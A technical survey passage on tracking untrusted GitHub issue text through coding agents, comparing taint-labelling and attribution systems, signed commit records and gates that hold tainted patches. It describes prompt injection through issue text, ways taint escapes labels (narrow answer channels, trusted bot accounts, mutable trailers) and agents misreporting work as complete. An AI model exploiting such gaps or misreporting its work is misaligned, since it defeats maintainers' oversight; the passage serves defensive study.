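One banking run shows how influence can go undetected even when tracking works correctly. The task was to change a password if a transaction looked suspicious. The planner saw the transactions' dates and amounts, which had trusted labels, and changed the password because one amount was high. It never read the untrusted subject lines, so it broke no rule. In a real account, though, the sender of a payment chooses the amount, and the label on that field would have to reflect the sender's control.

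Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) report in *APPA* that frontier models now resist AgentDojo's planted instructions without any defence, so zero successful attacks on that benchmark no longer distinguishes one system from another.

### Branches that absorb the taint

APPA (Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra) keeps the session label but lets the agent open a temporary copy of the session, called a child branch. Before each tool call, a monitor computes the label the session would have after the call. If opening issue 212 would lower the label, the agent must either explicitly accept the lower label or read the issue in a child branch.

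The child starts with a copy of the parent's conversation and the parent's label. It cannot start with a cleaner label, because it could then carry away whatever the parent had already read. Everything the child reads lowers only the child's label. Write L for the parent's label and ∧ for taking the more restrictive of two labels. If the agent abandons the child, L is unchanged. If the child returns a value v,

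L becomes L ∧ label(v).

So an ordinary written summary of issue 212 would bring the taint back. To avoid this, the parent can fix a narrow format for the answer before the child reads anything. The format allows true or false, bounded numbers and choices from a list, but no free text. The answer still counts as untrusted unless the project has decided in advance to trust answers in this format.

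Kravchenko and colleagues illustrate this with a parent agent whose child reads a public issue tracker and returns a ticket number, a severity and a component, while the parent's label stays clean. With four severities and sixteen components, the last two fields allow 64 combinations, or six bits. Six bits are too few to spell out the address of a doctored package, but they are enough to determine which of the sixteen components the parent edits, which is the kind of influence the label was supposed to record. The format check also does not verify that the answer is true, so a manipulated child can pick a false value from the list, as Kravchenko and colleagues stress.

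A branch isolates only a coding agent's conversation, so abandoning the branch does not undo what the child did outside the conversation. If the child edits uv.lock and the parent then commits the whole working directory, the change to the lock file could carry the parent's clean label. Preventing that requires labels on the files too, as in Costa and colleagues' scheme.

Kravchenko and colleagues ran APPA with three 2026 models on two benchmarks, one built around known threats to agents and one of their own with 20 corporate workflows. They recorded no successful attack in 1,320 guarded runs, and the agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark. On the corporate workflows, two setups built with Microsoft's FIDES tools completed 36–46% of tasks and let 26–35% of attacks succeed. The comparison does not isolate the effect of tracking, because the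 FIDES policies lacked several rules the tasks depended on, such as who exactly may receive a message.

The better evidence for branches is that removing them lowered task completion. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the full system completed 88% of the corporate tasks, compared with 56.5% without child branches, and no attack succeeded in either setup. None of this tests whether a patch is sound.

### Estimating influence from the record

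The three methods so far assign labels based on what the agent could have used, while NeuroTaint, a tool by Cai and colleagues, estimates what it did use. NeuroTaint takes the log of a finished run, including the model's written reasoning, and a list of which tools count as untrusted sources and which as sinks. It builds a graph connecting each source to the later steps it could have reached, and saves it so that the links persist across sessions.

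At each sink, NeuroTaint first looks for content carried over from the source. It checks for an exact marker that it added to the source, then for overlapping strings, then for similar meaning, and finally for a match with any one passage of a long document. If it finds nothing, it tests for control influence by replacing the source with a neutral placeholder and asking a model whether the agent would still have made the same call. It outputs a path from source to sink with a confidence score, which for control influence is the judging model's own estimate.

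Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios. Untrusted content influenced the sink in 200 of them, and NeuroTaint found 187 of those and raised 16 false alarms. It caught 37 of the 40 cases that relied on the counterfactual test. Most of its misses came after repeated paraphrasing or a delay in memory, and most of its false alarms came when the agent wrote about the same topic as the source without drawing on it.

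A FIDES baseline did far worse, with 92 misses and 106 false alarms, but the misses are weak evidence about the session rule. The baseline flagged nothing on four of the twenty agent frameworks, which accounts for 40 of the misses. It also missed more than half of the control cases, although a session label that marked every action after an untrusted read would have caught control influence within a session.

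NeuroTaint runs after an agent has acted, so it cannot stop the action. That matters less for code than for payments, because a patch usually waits in a pull request before it takes effect.

Other systems make a similar estimate while the agent runs, but they look for hijacking rather than influence. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, score how much a piece of context X supports a proposed action Y by removing it:

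Δ(X) = log P(Y | full context) − log P(Y | context without X).

Their system intervenes if an untrusted passage scores higher than the user's request, within a margin. The fix to src/parser.py would probably trigger it even if the report is honest, because the crash details in the issue make that particular edit likely.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) re-runs the step with a version of the outside text that keeps its information but weakens its force as a command, then flags any tool call that the agent no longer makes. The agent should still make a legitimate parser fix in the re-run, so AttriGuard would pass the edit even though the issue plainly influenced it. The paper excludes cases in which the user lets outside text entirely decide what the agent does, such as a request to complete the to-do list in a file that an attacker can change. A maintainer who asks an agent to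 "deal with issue 212" comes close to doing that.

### The four edits compared

In this table, FIDES uses the strict policy, and the agent passes issue text into its edits only through hidden variables. For APPA, the child returns only a component name, the project has decided to trust that answer, and the parent then makes the edits. The NeuroTaint column assumes the tool's verdicts are right. The second row shows what happens if the agent opens the issue before it fixes the typo.

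| Edit | Session label | FIDES | APPA | NeuroTaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| README, before the issue | approved | approved | approved | approved |
| README, after the issue | none | approved | approved | approved |
| src/parser.py | none | none | approved | none |
| uv.lock | none | none | approved | none |
| .github/workflows/test.yml | none | none | approved | none |

The session label is wrong about the late README fix. The APPA column is wrong about the last three edits if the component name led the agent to make them. That error comes from the decision to trust the answer. Without that decision, those edits would be labeled "none". The parent might never attempt the lock file and workflow edits if it learned only that the parser was at fault.

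### Marking too much and marking too little

Wrongly marking an edit as tainted takes some of a maintainer's attention, but wrongly marking one as clean can let it pass a gate meant to stop it. *GIF* (2026) associates the first error with conservative labels and the second with heuristic screeners, which can miss influence that builds up across prompts, tools and memory.

Marking too much as untrusted also causes problems. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes label creep in agents, where one untrusted message eventually lowers the label on everything because any earlier text could in theory affect the next action. The user then faces constant requests for confirmation and starts approving them without looking, so the label no longer protects anything.

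Making labels more precise requires evidence that a piece of text did not affect an edit, and a hosted model provides very little. He and colleagues note that systems built on commercial models cannot inspect activations or attention, the internal signals that might show which words affected an output. Asking the model to explain its edit does not solve this, because a hijacked model can produce a plausible justification.

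The removal test of Kim and colleagues needs the probability of an action under several versions of the context. Some hosted services do not provide these probabilities, so they use a smaller open model, Gemma-3-12B, as a stand-in. They cite research showing that such scores transfer well between models, but the test still measures Gemma's sensitivity to the issue rather than that of the model that wrote the patch.

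Zhong and colleagues tried something similar with attention scores from a small open model. When an agent's tool call did not depend on an earlier passage, between 74% and 86% of the scores fell below 0.2. When it did depend on one, 14% fell below 0.2 for agents running on GPT-4o and 44% for agents running on Claude. A cut-off at 0.2 would have missed much of the real influence on Claude agents. Zhong and colleagues instead train a network on the scores.

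Removing text one piece at a time can also miss text that shaped an edit. If two comments under issue 212 recommend the same package update, removing either one leaves the edit in place, so the test could miss both. Testing every combination soon requires many model calls. Zhong and colleagues estimate that an earlier method of this kind needs 16 to 64 extra calls for a scheme with four to six levels.

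RTBAS handles the uncertainty more usefully by estimating which passages matter, using either a second model or attention scores, and hiding the others before the agent produces its next step. If the estimate is wrong, the agent loses information it needed, but the hidden text cannot directly shape that step. The label then describes what the model actually received. Choosing the passages is still a weak point, because the second model has to read the untrusted text to do it. On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its policies, and task completion fell by about 2%.

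For a project using a hosted model, the safe default is to give each edit the combined label of everything in the context. A cleaner label needs a justification that doesn't depend on the model's own account of what influenced the edit. FIDES and RTBAS provide one by controlling what the model receives. Scores from a stand-in or judging model can help a maintainer decide which tainted edits to review first, but they are weak evidence that an edit is clean.

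## Attaching integrity labels to commits

A gate may run hours after the agent has finished, on a different machine, and after somebody has reordered or combined the agent's commits. The project therefore has to store each label where the gate can read it and the agent cannot rewrite it. The gate also has to be able to check whether the label still describes the code it is evaluating.

### How Git stores a commit

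Git, a version control system, stores a snapshot of the whole project for each commit. For every file, it calculates a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change. A tree lists the files' names and digests and has its own digest, so the tree's digest identifies the exact state of the project.

A commit is a short piece of text. It contains the tree's digest, the ID of the parent commit (a merge has two or more), the names of the author and committer, the dates, the message and sometimes a signature. The digest of that text is the commit's ID. Changing one word of the message therefore creates a new commit with a new ID, although the tree's digest stays the same. The author's name doesn't prove who wrote the commit, since anyone can type any name into Git's settings.

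Developers often copy or combine commits before they reach the main branch. A rebase copies a series of commits onto a newer starting point, and a cherry-pick copies a single commit onto another branch. A squash replaces several commits with one that contains all their changes. All three operations create commits with new IDs. A merge commit joins two lines of history and leaves the original commits unchanged.

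### Four places to put a label

A trailer is a line at the end of a commit message, such as "Co-authored-by:" followed by a name. Whoever makes the commit writes the trailer, so an agent that can run Git can add "Integrity: approved" to any commit it makes. Signing the commit would keep others from altering the line undetected, but it would not make the label true.

Git copies the commit message during a rebase or cherry-pick, so trailers survive both. But a copied trailer can be wrong if someone changed the code it described while resolving a conflict. Squashing is less predictable, because GitHub can build the new message from the old ones and the person merging can edit it. An earlier commit's trailer can end up in the middle of the new message, where Git's tools ignore it because they recognise trailers only in the last block.

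Git notes attach text to a commit without changing its ID. Git stores them in a separate part of the repository, where anyone with push access can add, edit or delete them. An ordinary clone does not download them. Each note belongs to one commit ID, so a copy of the commit does not automatically get the note. Users can configure Git to copy notes during a rebase, but not during a cherry-pick.

On GitHub, a pull request label belongs to the pull request, not to any commit. Only people with at least triage access and automations with the right permission can add one. If a maintainer adds the label "reviewed" and the agent then pushes another commit, the label stays. After the merge, the label remains on GitHub but is not part of the Git history.

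An attestation is a signed statement about how a piece of software was produced, tied to the software's exact content. In-toto, a framework for recording the steps of software production, defines a common layout with a subject, identified by digest, and a body containing the claims. Only someone with the signing key or identity can issue an attestation, and any alteration breaks the signature. To produce a false attestation, an attacker would have to steal the key or feed the signer false information.

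An attestation about a commit does not apply to a rebased or squashed copy, because the copy has a different ID. For a security label, this is better than a trailer, which Git copies whether or not it is still true. The attestation can also list the digest of the commit's tree. If the branch is up to date with main, a squash creates a commit with the same tree as the branch's last commit, so a gate could still match the two by that digest.

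| Place | Who can write it | Rebase | Squash | Cherry-pick | Merge commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trailer | Whoever makes the commit, including the agent | Copied | Depends on the final message | Copied | Stays on the originals |
| Git note | Anyone who can push notes | Left behind unless configured | Left behind when GitHub squashes | Left behind | Stays on the originals |
| Pull request label | Triage access or higher, and permitted bots | Stays on the pull request | Stays on the pull request | Left behind | Stays on the pull request |
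| Attestation | Holder of the signing identity | No longer matches | May match by tree | No longer matches | Still matches the originals |

The gate must also find what the attestation describes. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, examined 15 public repositories that had adopted attestation tools. Seven published only source code in their releases, so nobody could use those releases to check the link that the workflows declared.

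### What SLSA attests about source code

SLSA, an industry specification for supply-chain security, has a track for source code in its current version, 1.2. In this track, the platform that hosts the repository issues the attestations, not the contributor. The track has four cumulative levels. Level 1 requires version control, level 2 adds a reliable history, level 3 adds enforcement of the project's own rules, and level 4 adds review by two trusted people.

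From level 2, the platform issues provenance each time a protected branch moves, recording who made the change, when, and which controls were in force. A summary attestation then gives the highest level the revision meets. The platform must also prevent anyone from rewriting the branch's history, so copied commits mostly stop being a problem once a change reaches main.

None of this covers what the author had read. An agent could write the workflow edit after reading issue 212, and the commit could still reach level 4 if two trusted people approved it. The track exists to show that a project followed its process, so this is not a flaw in it.

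SLSA lets a project add its own properties to the summary, such as an integrity label, if their names begin with ORG_SOURCE_. The project decides what these properties mean. It could define ORG_SOURCE_INTEGRITY_APPROVED and have the platform include it only when the gate has checked the labels. But the platform might not issue any claims about commits on an unprotected working branch, where a coding agent does its work, so the evidence for the property would have to come from the software that runs the agent.

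### Marks for who wrote the code

Most marks in use today record authorship. Copilot's commits name the agent as author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. Agent Trace, an open format published in draft in early 2026 by the maker of the Cursor code editor, records whether a person, an AI or both wrote each range of lines and which model took part. It can also store a link to the conversation and a digest of the range, which helps a tool find the lines after they move.

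The Linux kernel has tried a simpler mark, an "Assisted-by" trailer on patches made with AI help. After the project's 2025 Maintainers Summit, the kernel developer Sasha Levin wrote a policy asking contributors to add it (It's FOSS, *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, 2026). The policy shipped with Linux 7.0. The trailer at first gave the tool and the model version. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, cut it to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that model names gave companies free advertising and maintainers little information.

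Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports that the maintainers decided in October to drop the trailer. About 10% of the 18,533 ordinary commits in Linux 7.3 up to its seventh release candidate had the trailer, although developers believed that AI use was much more common. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that many contributors did not know about the rule and others left the trailer out on purpose. Maintainers therefore could not conclude anything from a missing trailer.

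The current version of *AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, no longer mentions the trailer. It still forbids AI agents from adding "Signed-off-by", the line in which contributors certify that they have the right to submit the code, and makes the human submitter fully responsible for the contribution.

Maintainers still want to know how a patch came about. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes the Linux news site LWN on a suggestion to record this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. LPAR objects that it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code caused serious defects found later. An integrity label in a cover letter would have the same problem, because the letter is not part of the commit.

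The Linux kernel project comes closest to recording what influenced a commit in its *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, which encourages contributors to name their tools and the input they gave them, and to include the prompts when a short set of prompts produced most of the code. For issue 212, though, the prompt would be the maintainer's request to deal with the issue. It would not include the stranger's text, which the agent read later when it opened the page.

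These authorship marks would all be the same on the README fix and the workflow edit, since the same agent wrote both. Agent Trace's link to the conversation is more useful because a reviewer could follow it and find the issue. A gate, however, would need software to read the conversation and label its parts.

### A record for the issue 212 commits

An integrity record can include information that these marks omit. The record below is an example design. In this example, the agent puts the typo fix in one commit and the other three edits in a second, and each commit gets its own signed record, an in-toto attestation.

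| Field | Typo fix | Issue 212 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Digests of the commit, its parent and its tree | Digests of the commit, its parent and its tree |
| Sources read | Maintainer's task (approved); project code (merged); a digest of each | The same, plus issue 212 (none) and its digest |
| Lowest level read | approved | none |
| Level per file | README: approved | src/parser.py, uv.lock and .github/workflows/test.yml: none |
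| Policy | Digest of the labelling and gate rules | Digest of the labelling and gate rules |
| Tracking method | Whole-session label | Whole-session label |
| Issuer | Identity and version of the signing service | Identity and version of the signing service |

The subject includes the parent because the label describes a change, and a change is the difference between two trees. Without the tree's digest, the label could end up on code it was never about. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, measured a similar mistake with test results. They gave a model a correct program and asked it to revise it, sometimes supplying a failure report from an older, broken version. The model broke the program in 34 of 135 runs with the old report and in 4 of 135 with a current one. Their remedy is to attach to each piece of evidence a digest h of the code it came from, and to accept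 it only if

h = digest(current code).

A label needs the same check, because a signed record does not cover commits the agent pushes after the service signs it.

The sources need digests because an issue's author can edit the text after the agent has read it. A reviewer can compare the current text with the digest to see whether it has changed, but can't recover the old wording from the digest. Storing a copy would preserve the wording but could also capture credentials. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) found strings that looked like credentials in 1,326 log records from 16 of 45 real coding sessions, so their own log stores no content. A digest is safer for private files, though a copy of a public issue is harmless.

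The policy field also needs a digest, because a name such as "version 3" can later refer to different rules. AI systems are still usually identified by name. In Azarang's survey of 47 delivery platforms, none by default recorded a digest that covered an agent's model version, instructions and tools together. Of the 27 platforms that serve models or run agents, 16 kept numbered versions but used names that can be reassigned from one version to another.

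### Why the model must not write its own record

An earlier version of the Linux kernel documentation told AI assistants to add the "Assisted-by" trailer themselves. That is tolerable for a trailer added as a courtesy, but not for a security label, because a model that has read issue 212 may be acting on the stranger's instructions, which could include leaving the issue out of the record.

Models also make these mistakes without an attacker. In the sessions Khan and K S studied, agents marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing code, and for 186 of them (57.8%), nothing had checked the work between the edit and the mark. Of the 3,548 file changes that agents requested, 40 never succeeded. The record should therefore come from tool results, because even an accurate log of the model's requests would list edits that did not happen.

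GitHub Agentic Workflows already has most of the necessary parts. Its gateway could pass the list of sources and levels to the job that carries out the agent's requests. That job could then create the commit, read the tree's digest and sign the record. The agent would not hold the signing key or be able to write to the list. GitHub documents a log of the items the gateway filters out, but no such signed record.

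*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) proposes a similar separation for software and hardware projects. A gate issues a receipt tied to the exact artifact and a digest of the policy, and it reads the policy and the list of approvals from a location the agent cannot write to. Each source of evidence is accepted only for certain properties, so a test runner can establish that the tests passed but not that a human approved the change. By the same reasoning, a record of what the model read should be accepted only from the software that delivered the text to it.

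Koch's receipt has no field for the trust level of that text. Koch has published reference code, but its tests cover only scripted scenarios. Koch also reviewed products and research, closing the review on 23 September 2026, and found no public system that combined exact binding to the artifact and policy, rules for who may vouch for what, an inventory of influences, and a final check before the action.

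A gateway can list only what passes through it. If the agent runs a command that downloads a web page, or a test that prints text from a third-party package, that content may bypass the gateway. The service has to log those routes too, or record the level "none" whenever the agent used a route that the service could not observe.

A session's log also needs protection after the session ends. Khan and K S link the entries so that each digest covers the previous one:

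hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

Here eₙ is the nth entry, ‖ joins two strings and SHA-256 is a standard digest function. Changing an old entry changes every later digest. Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate the chain, so the signed record should include the last digest. In their prototype, the log took up a fifth as much space as the raw transcripts.

### Combining records

When somebody squashes several commits, each file gets the lowest level it had in any of them. With ilₖ(f) for the level that commit k's record gives file f,

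il(f) = min(il₁(f), …, ilₙ(f)),

leaving out commits that did not touch f. The new record lists every source from the old records. Squashing the two example commits gives the README "approved" and the other three files "none". The squashed commit as a whole is "none", so a gate that reads only one level per commit would hold the typo fix too. A maintainer who wants the typo fixed today should merge that commit separately.

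A later edit by a maintainer does not raise the level of src/parser.py, because the stranger's influence may remain in the surrounding lines. Only an endorsement can raise the level. If the squash leaves a file identical to its version in the parent commit, the file is no longer part of the change and is removed from the record.

A rebase or cherry-pick creates a new commit and usually a new tree, so it needs a new record. The signing service can compare the old and new patches and copy the old levels if the patches match. Git's patch-id command helps with this by computing a digest of a patch that ignores line numbers. By default it also ignores whitespace, which is dangerous in a Python project, where indentation determines which lines belong to a condition, so the service should use the option that keeps whitespace. If the patches differ, the affected files take the lower of their old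 level and the level of whoever introduced the change, whether a person or another agent session.

SLSA ties an approval to one repository and branch, so reviewed code generally needs a new review when somebody moves it elsewhere. If somebody cherry-picks a low-integrity commit to a release branch, the commit should keep its low integrity level but lose any earlier approval.

Merge commits are simpler because the original commits keep their IDs and records. A file that changed on only one side keeps that side's integrity level, and a file that changed on both takes the lower of the two levels. If a person or agent edits a file to resolve a conflict, that editor's level counts too.

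Some commits will have no record. The kernel's experience suggests that a missing mark should never count as a good one. When a commit from an agent's account has no record, the safe choice is to treat its label as "none".

### How a trusted account hides the taint

GitHub Agentic Workflows does not check for a record like this when it labels a pull request. Under GitHub's published rules, a pull request that Copilot opens from a branch inside the repository counts as "approved".

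Trusting such branches is sound for people, since only someone with write access can create one, but an agent's branch can be shaped by text from someone without that access. Suppose the description of Copilot's pull request for issue 212 repeats the stranger's account of the crash. A second agent, running as an agentic workflow with the default floor of "approved", then reviews open pull requests. The gateway would hide issue 212 from this agent but let it read the pull request, including the stranger's account.

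1. Copilot is not on the project's list of blocked users.
2. The pull request has no tag that lowers its level.
3. No tag or list of trusted users needs to raise it.
4. The pull request keeps its starting level, which is "approved".

This result is inferred from GitHub's published rules, not from a reported incident, and GitHub may have checks that its reference does not describe. But none of the listed steps depends on what the agent had read. The same would apply if a workflow that runs with a floor of "none", so that it can sort strangers' issues, opened a pull request from a branch inside the repository. The pull request would count as "approved" in the next workflow. Once somebody merged it, its commits would count as "merged", the highest level.

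A pull request can carry untrusted text under a trusted label even when no language model wrote it. GitHub gives Dependabot as an example of a trusted bot. Dependabot proposes updates to a project's packages, and its pull requests usually include release notes written by the packages' own maintainers. Those maintainers have no authority over the project, but under GitHub's rules an agent would receive their text labeled "approved".

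SLSA has a comparable category, the "trusted robot", for automation whose identity and code no one person can change alone. It gives Dependabot as an example. A project may let such a robot merge changes without the usual review. A coding agent could technically meet this definition even if a stranger's issue can influence what it does next, because the issue doesn't change the agent's account or program.

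Projects can partly fix this today with a refusal tag. The job that opens a pull request for a tainted session would add a tag such as "read-untrusted-text", and the project would list it among the tags that lower an item to "none". GitHub's rules let a refusal tag override both trusted users and approval tags. But the proxy that filters data for setup steps ignores these tags, so a pull request that a script fetches before the agent starts would still count as "approved". The tag also covers the whole pull request, including the typo fix.

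With signed records, the gateway could instead compute

il(pull request) = min(il(account), il(record)),

and treat a missing record from an agent's account as "none". Copilot's account would then set only an upper limit, and the session that read issue 212 would bring the pull request down to "none".

The rule depends on knowing which commits an agent made. Many developers run coding agents on their own computers and commit the result under their own names. If a maintainer's local agent reads issue 212 and the maintainer commits its code this way, the commit has a human author and no record, so the rule above labels it "approved". A signed record would help only if the maintainer's tools produced one and the project required it.

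## Holding tainted patches for review

Coding agents mostly change ordinary source code, such as src/parser.py in the issue 212 example. A gate can be more lenient with these files than with a workflow file, because a bad line in the parser does no harm until somebody runs or merges it. The project can therefore let an agent propose a tainted patch, and the project can decide later whether to apply it.

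### Proposing and applying

GitHub Agentic Workflows already separates these two steps. The agent has only read access, and a second job carries out its requests after the agent has exited. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* and the October 2026 specification describe what then happens to a patch.

1. The agent edits files and commits them in its own copy of the repository. The workflow exports these commits as one patch, covering everything since the commit the agent started from.
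2. The patch and the request to open a pull request travel to the second job through GitHub's storage for workflow files. The specification forbids other routes, such as a shared folder or a network connection, because this storage keeps an audit log and makes tampering evident.
3. The second job, which has write permission, checks the request before it changes anything on GitHub. By default it allows one pull request per run, with at most 100 files and 1,024 KB of changes.
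4. The job fetches the latest version of the main branch, applies the patch on a new branch, pushes that branch and opens a draft pull request.

An attacker who takes over the agent can therefore read what the agent can read and submit a proposal, but cannot push anything directly. The attacker may still control the proposal's contents, and GitHub accepts that the agent controls the content of what the job pushes.

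An agent's pull requests are drafts by default "for safety", according to the specification, and the agent cannot override the setting. GitHub does not let anyone merge a draft until somebody marks it as ready for review. This holds a patch for review only if maintainers keep drafts on and do not enable another output that lets an agent mark a pull request as ready. A separate, experimental output lets an agent merge pull requests, but never into the default branch.

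Some workflows also merge automatically once a pull request meets the project's conditions. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* warns that successfully requesting a review does not prove that the repository requires one. A project that relies on review needs a rule on the main branch that requires review before merging.

A second model can also examine the proposal before the privileged job acts on it. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, this model reads the patch and the workflow's purpose and checks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious patches. Any positive finding blocks the output. GitHub has since added a milder "caution" result that stops automatic merging until someone reviews the change.

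A legitimate fix for issue 212 should pass the detector and still keep its tainted label. The detector is also a language model reading material that a stranger helped shape, so its approval should not raise the patch's integrity label.

### Why the tests wait

By default, no automated tests start on the agent's draft. GitHub's *Triggering CI* explains that a pull request created with a workflow's default token does not start other workflows, which keeps automations from triggering each other. As a side effect, people could accidentally merge these pull requests untested. Since June 2026, a user with write access can approve the test run, according to GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026).

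Approval also protects the project, because the tests run the agent's code, possibly in a workflow with access to sensitive information. A maintainer should therefore look over a tainted patch before starting its tests, even though the results would help them judge it.

A project can avoid the wait by giving the second job a separate access token, which the job uses to push an empty commit that starts the tests. An empty commit leaves the tree unchanged, so a label tied to that tree still matches. The job could also open the pull request with a maintainer's token, but then the maintainer would appear as its author, and a gate that checks changes by account would treat the agent's work as the maintainer's.

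GitHub also offers an experimental output that lets an agent approve waiting test runs. The privileged job blocks the approval if any related pull request changes a protected file, or if the maintainer has not listed the workflow as allowed.

### A decision table for the gate

Under these defaults, the typo fix and the parser fix both arrive as untested drafts that a person has to review. GitHub's specification warns that manual approval creates bottlenecks. A gate that checks integrity labels can reserve human review for the changes that need it.

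The example project could use the table below. "Accept" means the gate adds no hold and the project's usual merge rules apply. "Review" means the change stays a draft until someone with authority over the project approves that exact version. "Refuse" means the gate does not apply the change and reports why.

| Label on the edit | Documentation | Source code and tests | Protected file |
|---|---|---|---|
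| approved or higher | Accept (README typo fix) | Accept | Review |
| unapproved or none | Review | Review (src/parser.py) | Refuse (uv.lock, test.yml) |
| blocked | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Under the rule from the previous section, an edit from an agent's account without a signed record counts as "none". The "blocked" row should rarely apply, because the gateway is supposed to keep text from blocked accounts away from the agent. If it does apply, an earlier step has failed, and a maintainer should investigate before anyone reads the patch. The last column is stricter because changes to protected files can take effect in ways a reviewer easily misses.

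The README is a borderline case. GitHub protects README.md by default because agents often load it as context. The project in the example has taken it off the protected list; otherwise the typo fix would fall in the last column and need a review. A whole-session label would put a typo fix made after the agent opened issue 212 in the middle row, which would add the small task of reviewing a one-word correction.

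People merge whole pull requests, so a pull request gets the strictest outcome of any file in it. If the agent submits all four edits together, the gate refuses them all because of the lock file and the workflow. A maintainer can avoid this by raising the limit on pull requests per run, since GitHub gives each one its own branch and an independent patch. The agent can then split its edits across pull requests without weakening the gate, because the gate determines each outcome from the files.

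Splitting does not always work. If the parser fix needs a newer version of a package, its tests will fail without the lock file change, and a maintainer will have to update the package separately.

### Why the fix depends on the report

A simpler gate would reject every tainted patch. This would follow Biba's write rule exactly, but it would also block the work the maintainer assigned.

A useful patch has to depend on issue 212, because the issue reports which input crashes the parser. A patch written without that information would fix the bug only by luck. But depending on the issue also lowers the patch's integrity label.

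A maintainer could reproduce the crash and write the task from scratch so that the agent can work without reading the issue. This is reasonable for sensitive code, but the maintainer would already have done much of the work.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, accepts that patches may legitimately depend on untrusted text, since the task often comes from an issue or a failing test. On this view, the dependence makes a patch useful but does not authorise anyone to apply it, so the paper's system, Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI), separates what may influence an action from what may authorise it.

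### What CXI checks

CXI is a gate that sits directly in front of a sink. It addresses authority laundering, in which text that should serve only as evidence ends up determining a privileged action. For example, a test log may show which file failed, but it should not mark a change as approved.

The gate first writes the proposed action in a standard form called a manifest, which includes the sink, the operation, the current state of the repository, the version of the policy and the contents of the request. It admits a manifest m only if three conditions hold:

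Admit(m) ⇒ Fields(m) ∧ Effects(m) ∧ Invoke(m)

The first condition covers protected fields, the parts of a request that choose or authorise an effect, such as the operation, the target path or the approval status. Untrusted text may determine a protected field only through a typed release. A model proposes a value for the release, and trusted code converts it to a standard form, checks it against the repository and issues it for one field only. A released file path from issue 212 could fill the path field, but the gate would reject it in the field that selects a test target.

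This rule also covers control influence. If an agent takes a tool's name from a trusted list but chooses that tool because of something in the issue, CXI counts the choice as untrusted.

Patches need the second condition, because no narrow format can hold arbitrary code. Trusted code works out exactly what the patch would do to the repository, and a validator, a program that applies the project's rules, decides whether that effect is acceptable. The resulting exact-effect authorisation covers the base commit (the commit the patch applies to), the paths, the old and new contents of each file, the file permissions, and any renames or symbolic links. Just before the change takes effect, the gate checks that

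effect about to happen = effect authorised.

The authorisation fails if someone changes a line after validation or applies the same patch to another repository or commit.

The third condition covers the event itself, because even a well-formed request can be wrong if untrusted text caused the agent to repeat it, schedule it or send it in bulk. CXI therefore requires a single-use permission for the manifest. A ledger marks the permission as used and returns a lease, and the sink accepts only requests with a lease. In ten tests with deliberate faults, the system tried to use permissions 29 times. The ledger rejected 19 attempts, treated two as harmless retries and never admitted the same action twice.

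This is how the parser fix would look under these rules.

| Part of the request | What may authorise it | What the gate rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a pull request | The maintainer's task and the project's policy | Another operation that the issue suggested |
| The path src/parser.py | A typed release for the path field | The same path used as a command |
| The new code | An exact-effect authorisation | Any edit after validation |
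| Approval status | A reference to an approval in the project's own records | The word "approved" copied from a comment |
| The pull request's description | None needed, since it is inert text | The description used as an instruction |
| Sending the request | A single-use permission | A second submission or an unplanned retry |

CXI treats the inert description as untrusted again if another agent reads it and can act on it. This closes the gap described in the previous section, where a stranger's account of the crash could reach a second agent under Copilot's "approved" label.

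To apply these conditions, the gate needs information about what influenced each field. With an open-weight model, the software running it can mask the untrusted text while the model writes a protected field. With a hosted model, CXI uses an arrangement similar to FIDES's quarantined model, in which one component reads the issue and returns only typed facts for the protected fields.

### Binding a patch to its base commit

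CXI is stricter than GitHub when the main branch changes while the agent is working. GitHub's job first tries to combine the patch with the newer version of the branch. If that produces conflicts, the job applies the patch to the commit the agent started from and leaves the conflicts for a person to resolve.

Under CXI, combining the patch with a newer version would need a new authorisation, because the base commit has changed. GitHub's fallback would keep the original authorisation valid, since it applies the patch to the original base commit. The stricter rule is useful because two changes can merge without a conflict and still break each other, for example if one renames a function's argument and the other calls the function with the old name.

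On a busy project, this could mean repeating the validation many times a day. A sensible compromise is to authorise the patch on the agent's original commit and check it once more just before the merge.

Each system also covers a gap in the other. CXI protects only routes that pass through its gate, so an agent with its own push access could bypass it. GitHub's read-only agent closes that route, but the privileged job does not check whether anyone has authorised the patch. Neither system relies on the agent's description of a patch. When GitHub's job pushes to an existing pull request, it takes the patch's size and starting point from the patch itself and ignores any figures the agent supplies.

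### The test on code repositories

Santos-Grueiro ran coding agents on 400 repository episodes with the full system switched on.

| Outcome | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task safely | 231 | 58% |
| Output that the system could not parse | 73 | 18% |
| Parsed, but no authorisation for the effect | 61 | 15% |
| Authorised and executed, but failed the task | 35 | 9% |

The test recorded no unauthorised execution. This is expected if the code works as designed, because a fixed program makes the decision and rejects anything without authority. The result is good evidence that the gate worked on these tasks, but it cannot reveal a mistake in the policy, since the policy defines what counts as unauthorised.

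The completion rate is a better guide to practical use. Parse failures were the largest cause of lost work, and they result from the model's formatting rather than any security decision. Better models or a more forgiving format could reduce them. The 61 unauthorised cases are harder to interpret because the results do not show how many of those patches were sound. The 35 failures matter most to a maintainer, because they mean that about one in eight of the 266 patches the gate let through did not do the job.

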